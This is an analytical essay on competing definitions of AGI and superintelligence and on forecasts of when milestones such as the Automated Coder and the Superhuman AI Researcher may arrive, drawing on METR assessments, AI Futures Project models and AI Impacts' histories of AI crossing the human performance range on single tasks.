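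Scoring above the median on every faculty is much harder than doing so on one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would score above the median on all of them. In people, though, abilities tend to be correlated. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one adult in 11 would do so. Under those assumptions, an AI that met this standard would do something that roughly nine in ten of the adults in the sample could not, which fits poorly with Legg's aim of setting a standard that ordinary people meet.

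The 99th percentile is well short of full AGI. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about one chance in a thousand of including somebody with a one-in-a-million talent, so a system could beat everyone in the sample and still compose far less well than a great composer. The paper acknowledges that no practical sample would capture the full human range. Nobody could produce a complete profile when the paper came out in March 2026, because there were large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

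### Percentiles of skilled adults

The 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues sorts AI systems on a grid. One side of the grid is generality, with a column for narrow systems and a column for general ones. The other is performance. Level 0 covers software such as calculators, and the levels above it are as follows:

| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
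| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The protein program AlphaFold was at level 5 in the narrow column. According to *AGI Defined*, a summary of the paper, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and similar chatbots of 2023 at level 1 in the general column, although the chatbots may have reached level 2 on some tasks. The summary also identifies the main obstacle to forecasting these levels, which is that the paper neither lists the tasks a general system must perform nor gives a method for choosing them.

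The two columns are also crude, because a system that can do 50 kinds of task and one that can do 5,000 might both count as general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who criticized the grid for this. They proposed five levels of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

Level 2 in the general column resembles Legg's minimal AGI, but each is stricter than the other in one respect, so either could be reached first. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), level 2 requires median performance "across most tasks", whereas Legg allows no failures. A system that could do 900 of 1,000 tasks would probably reach level 2 but would not be minimal AGI. However, level 2 compares the system with people who have the relevant skill. Most people can't translate Finnish, so minimal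 AGI wouldn't have to, but if a level 2 system attempted it, its performance would be compared with that of Finnish speakers.

Definitions vary even within Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), another paper that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at the human median on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with level 2. In September, the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and has Legg as a director. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that its launch essay defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is a broader requirement, so anyone who took a date from one document and a definition from the other could be wrong by years.

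Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. On the grid, superintelligence begins once a system outperforms every individual human, which would happen at the same time as Legg's full AGI or very soon after. *From AGI to ASI* requires much more. According to AI寒武纪's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary of the paper, a superintelligence would have to outperform a team of tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, in almost every field. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) places AGI and superintelligence on a single continuum. If that is right, no natural boundary separates them, and each author has to choose where to draw it.

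### Ten abilities in one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive abilities. The score covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence on which psychologists have based most modern IQ tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The paper includes scores for two OpenAI models.

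| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn and remember new things, such as the plot of a film or a colleague's preferences. Both models scored zero on it. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, so it had no scores for the far more capable systems released since.

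The total score can rise quickly for years while memory storage, the ability that will decide the date of AGI, makes no progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart and their totals differ by 30 points, so a straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on memory storage, and a straight line through those scores never reaches the maximum of 10.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the related objection that the average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. Averages work better for people because someone who does well on one kind of mental test usually does fairly well on the others, so a person with a high average rarely lacks an ability entirely. AI systems have much more uneven abilities.

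Fourati's alternative is a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalize weak abilities. The ordinary average is the most lenient. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is stricter, and the strictest rule counts only the weakest ability. The table below applies these three rules to GPT-5's published scores and to some invented variations, with each ability scored out of 100.

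| Scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 as published | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 1 | 57 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| Memory storage at 0, all others at 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The system in the last row is 90% of the way to AGI by the ordinary average, but because it can't store new memories, an employer would have to explain the same things to it every morning. If every ability had to pass, the system would be no closer to AGI than one that scored zero on everything, which seems too harsh for a measure of progress. The geometric mean jumps from 0 to 39 when memory storage improves from nothing to almost nothing, so a single lucky test result could raise the score sharply.

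Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, rather than zero, because the calculation replaces zero with a tiny positive number. A number a hundred times smaller would have given about 10%. Fourati prefers a measure that averages the results over a range of strictness, from lenient to fairly harsh. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati supports this measure by noting that GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, since there is no reason a benchmark score should equal a percentage of the way to AGI.

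The objection to averages doesn't affect the definition of AGI itself, because each ability contributes at most 10 points and a system can reach 100% only if all ten are complete. The average is misleading only below 100%, as a measure of how much remains to be done. The objection would affect the milestone if someone counted 90% as AGI.

The score also depends on the weight given to each ability. Aguilera Briones points out that the psychological theory is independent of the AI debate, but that people who apply it to AI still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the results. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If the total excluded memory storage, it would score 63%.

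Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, according to AGI Society, and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. A system could fail any two completely and still meet this standard, which falls between an average score and a requirement to pass every task.

### Famous theorems before ordinary skills

AI hasn't developed in the order that Legg's scale seems to describe, from ordinary ability to exceptional ability. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Very few people in history have done anything comparable. Yet two months earlier, the DeepMind Institute had written in its launch essay that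 AI systems still failed at some basic tasks, though it expected developers to close those gaps soon.

In the 2025 interview, Legg gave examples of such failures. AI systems were poor at learning new skills over a long period, which people do when they start a new job. They could recognize a red car and a blue car in a picture but had trouble judging which was actually bigger when one was further away. They also struggled to count the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. The visual examples may well be out of date after a year of fast progress.

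It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks an ordinary ability or its testers have withheld something it needs. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the goal and the rules without instructions. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. People don't lose their train of thought between moves, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. But a few hours in a new game is much less than months in a new job, so this result doesn't address Legg's point about learning.

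None of this means that full AGI could precede minimal AGI on Legg's scale. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, and the whole range includes what people typically do, so a system that fails at something ordinary can't be full AGI, however many theorems it has proved. But uneven progress can shrink the interval between them to nothing. Suppose that AI reached each level of three abilities in the following years:

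| Ability | Ordinary level | Exceptional level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 2023 | 2026 |
| Visual reasoning | 2027 | 2029 |
| Learning a job over several months | 2030 | 2030 |

In one scenario, minimal AGI arrives in 2030, when AI gains the last ordinary human ability it lacked. Full AGI arrives the same year, because AI either already has every exceptional human ability or gains the remaining ones along with that last ordinary one. This could happen if the hard part is getting an AI to learn on the job at all, and more computing power then quickly makes it better at this than any person.

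If the higher milestone requires only most tasks, a system could reach it before the lower one. A system at the 99th percentile on 95% of tasks would be a Virtuoso AGI on the grid of Morris and colleagues, but it wouldn't yet be minimal AGI if it couldn't do some of the other 5% as well as a typical person. On present trends, this order seems quite likely.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a reason to expect a shorter interval than the three to six years Legg gave in 2025, since AI has already covered part of the exceptional end. But mathematics may be an unusually favorable case. According to AI寒武纪's summary, *From AGI to ASI* argues that current systems mostly recombine concepts humans have already defined, and that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute this argument,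 because people had already posed the question, and VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. A new physical theory confirmed by experiments would be much better evidence against it. VentureBeat mentions an AI-assisted framework for quantum gravity from the same month, but describes it only as a candidate.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

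Some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued this in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, and he still held the view when George Musser interviewed him in September 2026 for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate questions. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks.

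One objection is that language doesn't work this way in people. Brain damage can leave someone unable to speak or understand words but still able to play chess or do mathematics. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can now use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

This view conflicts less with the levels paper than it appears to, because Morris and colleagues also classed the chatbots of 2023 as general, at level 1, which they called "Emerging AGI". The disagreement is largely about whether level 1 should be called simply "AGI". A definition that early language models already met is of little use to forecasters, because it leaves them nothing to predict.

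Others deny that AGI has arrived, but their reasons don't all concern the same milestone. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to absorb the whole internet, and would learn and reason better than people from far less reading. That may be a good account of intelligence, but Legg, Morris and Hendrycks all judge a system by what it can do, so inefficient learning wouldn't disqualify it under any of their definitions.

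Ben Goertzel said that GPT-6 Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is evidence against full AGI but hardly against minimal AGI, since most people don't compose symphonies either, and a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would far exceed that standard.

Legg's own objection is the most relevant to minimal AGI. In September 2026, after Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature, as Constantin reports. Under Legg's definition, a single ordinary task that the best system can't do is enough to make Huang's statement premature, and the DeepMind Institute wrote in its essay that there were still several. Legg isn't a neutral judge, because Google DeepMind competes with OpenAI, whose model prompted Huang's remark. But anyone who thinks minimal AGI exists can easily check Legg's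 claim by asking for the list of failures and testing a current model on it.

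## Milestones defined by what an AI company would choose

Legg would test for AGI by searching for an ordinary task that AI can't do. The AI Futures Project begins instead with a choice between workforces. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of how AI might automate AI research, and the later updates to it use four main milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding;
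- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI;
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work;
- superintelligence (ASI): at virtually all cognitive tasks, AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

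AC and SAR depend on what an AI company would choose, while TED-AI and ASI compare AI with people directly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. This definition is therefore far more demanding than Metaculus's weak AGI or Legg's minimal AGI, though it doesn't require a robot.

The definition of ASI only works where both leads can be measured on a scale. In chess, a typical grandmaster has a rating of about 2500 and the best player about 2850, so a superintelligent player would need about 3550, roughly the level of the best chess programs. Nobody has a comparable scale for running a company or diagnosing patients. An earlier definition, in AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, required AI to be "vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task". This definition is vaguer about how far ahead AI must be, but it allows no exceptions.

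### Why outsiders can't easily check

Under the definition of AC, the company weighs AI's strengths against its weaknesses, so AC can exist while human engineers are still useful. Suppose a company can get 100 units of programming done with engineers and AI together, 60 with AI alone and 50 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so AC exists, but firing the engineers would still cut its output by 40%.

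*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. AC would require a larger sacrifice, since a company would have to choose losing all its engineers over having no AI at all.

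These are answers to a hypothetical question, and such surveys can be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own experience of how hard it is to get calibrated answers to them.

Even people with inside access can be unsure whether a milestone has been reached. METR's reviewers saw extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

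### How the model dates the Automated Coder

The model originally used METR's time horizons. METR times people on a set of software tasks and estimates the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter measure. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 revision, puts the newer trend at about tenfold a year.

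To turn that trend into a date for AC, forecasters have to guess the horizon at which a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, cut that guess from three years to one year, at 80% reliability, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, the new guess brought AC forward by about six months.

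The choice of tasks can matter even more. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks with easily checked results and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the same rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

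By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to AC, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other methods. The one they trust most extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers. The other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Revenue is easy to measure, but forecasters still have to guess how much a company would be earning when AC arrived.

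All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each forecaster guessed the threshold for all three methods.

### Twenty-one months from 2x to 20x

In the simplest version of the speedup method, a speedup of 2x means that engineers get their work done twice as fast with AI. At 1x AI adds nothing, so the method extrapolates the speedup minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2x, a doubling of the excess every five months, and AC at 20x. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19:

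log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. The table below changes one number at a time.

| Assumption | Current speedup | Doubling time | Speedup at AC | Date of AC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| Anthropic staff's average estimate | 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
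| Top of METR's measured range | 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| Faster doubling | 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| Full model's threshold | 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

The threshold for AC matters least, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. The current speedup matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. Anthropic staff's estimates averaged 4x in an April survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

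The growth rate also comes largely from staff surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of the speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the amount above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later figure reflected Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought growth was slower. Employees probably overestimate the speedup, but that wouldn't explain the rise unless they had also come to overestimate it much more.

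### From coding to superintelligence

AI that does all the coding lets researchers set up experiments faster, but somebody still needs research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. SAR follows AC quickly if AI already has good research taste when AC arrives, if that taste improves fast, and if a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't cancel most of the benefit of faster coding.

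Once AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone, it can improve AI without human researchers. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but each generation of AI is better at choosing experiments. If this skill improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's capabilities takes less time than the one before.

Small differences in this balance greatly change how long a series of doublings takes. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 27 months. If every doubling takes six months, ten take five years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten take 13 years.

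The forecasts for the intervals are correspondingly wide:

| Interval | Forecast | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AC to SAR | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | About 13 months |
| AC to TED-AI | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | At most about 15 months |
| AC to ASI | Lifland, December 2025 | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
| Full coding automation to ASI | AI 2027 scenario, slowed to 65% of its pace | About 18 months |

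Kokotajlo's intervals are differences between median dates, so they are rough. They put TED-AI very soon after SAR.

Eli Lifland's model gave only a 43% chance that ASI would follow AC within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. If the probability between one and three years is spread evenly, the median gap is about 28 months. That matches the Metaculus median for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence, but Lifland's forecast starts from a much more advanced AI and leaves a 40% chance that the gap will exceed three years.

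Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, set limits on the time from AC to TED-AI. In a quarter of the simulations, he required it to last at least six months, to allow for delays that the model might have missed. He also capped it at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with each of the four options equally likely.

The last row of the table comes from AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

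The researcher Tom Davidson has built separate models of the same process. An early one estimated how much more computing power and how much better software AI would need to go from automating 20% of research tasks to all of them. Its estimate for AGI was 2040, but the AI Futures Project says newer data move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A simpler Davidson model implied in November 2026 that superintelligence was about a year away, provided better software could keep accelerating progress without additional computing power, which is one of the main points in dispute.

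### How the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AC median | Lifland's AC median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the April change to faster growth in METR's time horizons, results from new models and Kokotajlo's lower threshold for AC. In August, Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range for AC's arrival was January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's was June 2027 to October 2070. So the two forecasters agreed fairly closely on how soon AC could arrive and differed mostly on how late it might arrive.

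An earlier revision had instead moved the date later. The model published with AI 2027 put a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028, and its replacement in December 2025 put it in 2032. Most of that change came from modeling AI's contribution to research differently, rather than from new evidence. Because a change of method can move the date by several years, a median given to the month is far less precise than it looks.

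The largest revision came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Until then, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September. Metaculus forecasters have to allow for a possible slowdown, so their dates should be somewhat later even if they agree with these forecasts about the technology.

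### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The November revision depended mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined private data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

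According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate of the speedup was 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. The estimate was based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

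METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

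The AI Futures Project concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the old rate. A simple calculation gives about the same answer, since 1.9x is 0.9 above the old rate and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72. The same calculation with the 1.4x estimate puts AI's contribution at only about 1.3x.

Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model had given a less than 4% chance of an AI speedup of at least 1.7x by November. The median date for SAR was February 2027 in the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and later in those that also had a speedup of 1.2x in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

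The February date deserves little confidence. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures matched the estimate, so the result depends on unusual combinations of assumptions. Such a low match rate could mean that either the model or the estimate is wrong, and the filter is valid only if the estimate is right. The forecasters looked for mistakes in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

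### Whether AI explains the acceleration

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than 2x. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

AI improves through more training compute and better methods. If methods account for half to two-thirds of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

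Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays on trend, making discovery 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses the current speedup is about 10x. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported about 12x.

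Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but now thinks speedups this large are implausible. Tadepalli calculates that if researchers worked seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than lose its best AI. The 40% of headcount that the OpenAI researchers would give up implies a speedup of only about 1.3x, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

That survey probably understates AI's usefulness, because its baseline was GPT-5.2 rather than no AI. It also concerned a different company. Tadepalli grants that the true speedup is probably higher than 1.3x, though not by much.

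Tadepalli's other explanation is experiment compute, which METR did not rule out, though it did rule out training compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as the old trend implied, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI.

Tadepalli's two effects multiply to roughly 1.4x (1.24 × 1.11). That would explain all the acceleration in METR's lower estimate but less than half of the acceleration in its main estimate, so much of the dispute depends on which estimate is right. METR's researchers saw evidence that Tadepalli didn't, which is a reason to give their 80% guess some weight, but they call it very uncertain.

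Google DeepMind's recent progress is another reason to doubt that AI assistance is already decisive. Tadepalli argues that its newest models caught up with the leaders' public models even though its research automation looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI assistance were decisive, the company with the most of it should have pulled further ahead. However, Anthropic may still have a large lead in unreleased models.

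### Inventing a training method

SAR would require AI to replace researchers, not just speed them up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI can replace them. AI agents had to invent a machine-learning technique that improved a model as much as the technique in a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

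The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. That is a poor result for systems that might replace the world's best researchers about a year later.

The test covers a single invention, and the agents had far less computing power than a leading company could give them. AI could also accelerate research considerably without inventing anything, if it wrote the code and ran the experiments while people supplied the ideas. In August, Lifland and colleagues had cited more favorable preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Those results covered only tasks with checkable answers, so they don't contradict Epoch AI's. Together, the two sets of results suggest that AI is better at choosing among experiments than at inventing a new method.

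### Whether a superhuman researcher leads quickly to AGI

SAR could arrive in 2027 without TED-AI following soon after. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress in building AI, which is little evidence of whether automated researchers could build AI that outperforms lawyers, managers or doctors at their jobs. Research on those abilities might need data that companies can only collect slowly, from work whose quality is hard to judge.

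In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects the transition to be quick, because a company with SAR could use it to build better AI of every kind. But he is less confident than the AI Futures Project about when it will start, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A superhuman researcher might well find ways to learn from less data, but it would still have to wait two years to see whether its advice on a two-year business project had worked. Current models' benchmark scores can also overstate how well they do ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

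## How long AI took to pass from ordinary to best human performance on single tasks

Forecasts of the time between general milestones come from judgment or models, because no such interval has yet been completed and measured. AI has already gone from a human beginner's level to that of the best people on some single tasks, and AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has compiled histories of how long this took. For each task, its researchers choose a way to measure performance, such as ratings or head-to-head matches, and count the years from when a machine first reached beginner level to when one first reached the top human level.

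| Task | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957, a beginner's rating | 2006, a higher rating than any human's | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956, probably beginner level | 1994, level with the world champion | About 38 |
| Go | 1987 or earlier, better than beginners | 2017, better than the top-ranked player | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998, beats new players | 2018, beats a strong professional | About 20 |
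| Recognizing images | 2012, better than untrained people | 2015, better than a trained person | 3 |

### How solid the dates are

Chess has the best records because players have numerical ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program had a rating of about 800, typical of a beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any person had reached by 2020. The end date is fairly secure, but the start date comes from an unsourced graph, and another graph shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950.

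The other starting dates are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies on a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It is unclear how well the program played, and part of the evidence is a reported rise in IBM's share price. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) could show only that programs were better than beginners by 1987, so that crossing may have taken much longer than 30 years. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases its starting date on private conversations with people who write programs for the game.

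Some of the end dates are earlier than the evidence supports. The draughts program Chinook became champion after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of illness, and it never beat Tinsley. The StarCraft program AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who seems to have finished 13th on that year's circuit, which doesn't show that it could beat the best player.

AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition than in the games, but that range is also the least certain. In the ImageNet test, a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture shows, and only one has to be correct. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five untrained people, whose median error rate was 19%. A neural network got 15.3% wrong in 2012. The better of two people who had studied the categories got 5.1% wrong, which served as the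 top human level, and a network beat that in 2015. Hardly anyone practices this task, so nobody knows how well a human champion could do.

*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a separate project with a similar method, treats the same 5.1% as average human performance. It dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program halved that error rate. The same 2015 result therefore falls in the middle of the human range in this project, but at the end of it in the other history.

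The same project gives 18 years for a form of poker with fixed bets, from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. But being unbeatable is a higher standard than being better than the best human. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals.

### Chess from four starting points

The choice of starting level changes the duration more than most of these doubts about dates do. AI Impacts puts the average chess player at 1500 and the start of professional level at 2200, but gives no dates for machines reaching those ratings. A steady climb from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006 would be about 43 points a year, which gives rough dates:

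| Starting level | Rating | Year at a steady pace | Years until 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 800 | 1957 | 49 |
| Average player | 1500 | 1973 | 33 |
| Lowest professional level | 2200 | 1990 | 16 |
| Typical grandmaster | 2500 | 1997 | 9 |

The real climb was surely less even. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* estimates that going from 1300 to 2800 took roughly 40 years, compared with 35 at this steady pace. The estimate only loosely confirms the 35-year figure, because it comes from a graph whose later years appear to be a projection.

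The intervals also depend on the choice of end date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but AI Impacts doesn't use that date because winning one match doesn't prove that a program is stronger overall. Using it would take nine years off every row and eliminate the interval from a typical grandmaster.

Most adults play chess at about a beginner's level, if they play at all, so the 49-year figure is the fairer comparison for milestones that start from typical people, such as weak AGI or Legg's minimal AGI. The figure of 9 or 16 years is more relevant to a milestone that starts from professionals.

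However, AI that starts near the top of the human range can still take many years to match the best humans. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* follows programs that look for a diabetic eye disease in photographs. The first, in 1996, detected 88% of cases, compared with an average of 82% for eye specialists, but it raised false alarms for about 16% of healthy eyes, while the specialists did so for 5%. In late 2016, a Google program matched the specialists overall, detecting 97.5% of cases and raising false alarms for less than 7% of healthy eyes. Johnson describes the interval as about ten years, but those dates are twenty years apart.

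### The Mathematical Olympiad and ARC-AGI-3

AI's most striking recent advance through the human range was in the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for pre-university students. Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to solve six problems worth 42 points in total.

| Year | Best announced AI score | Human results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 28 | About 60 of more than 600 students scored higher |
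| 2025 | 35 | 5 students had perfect scores |
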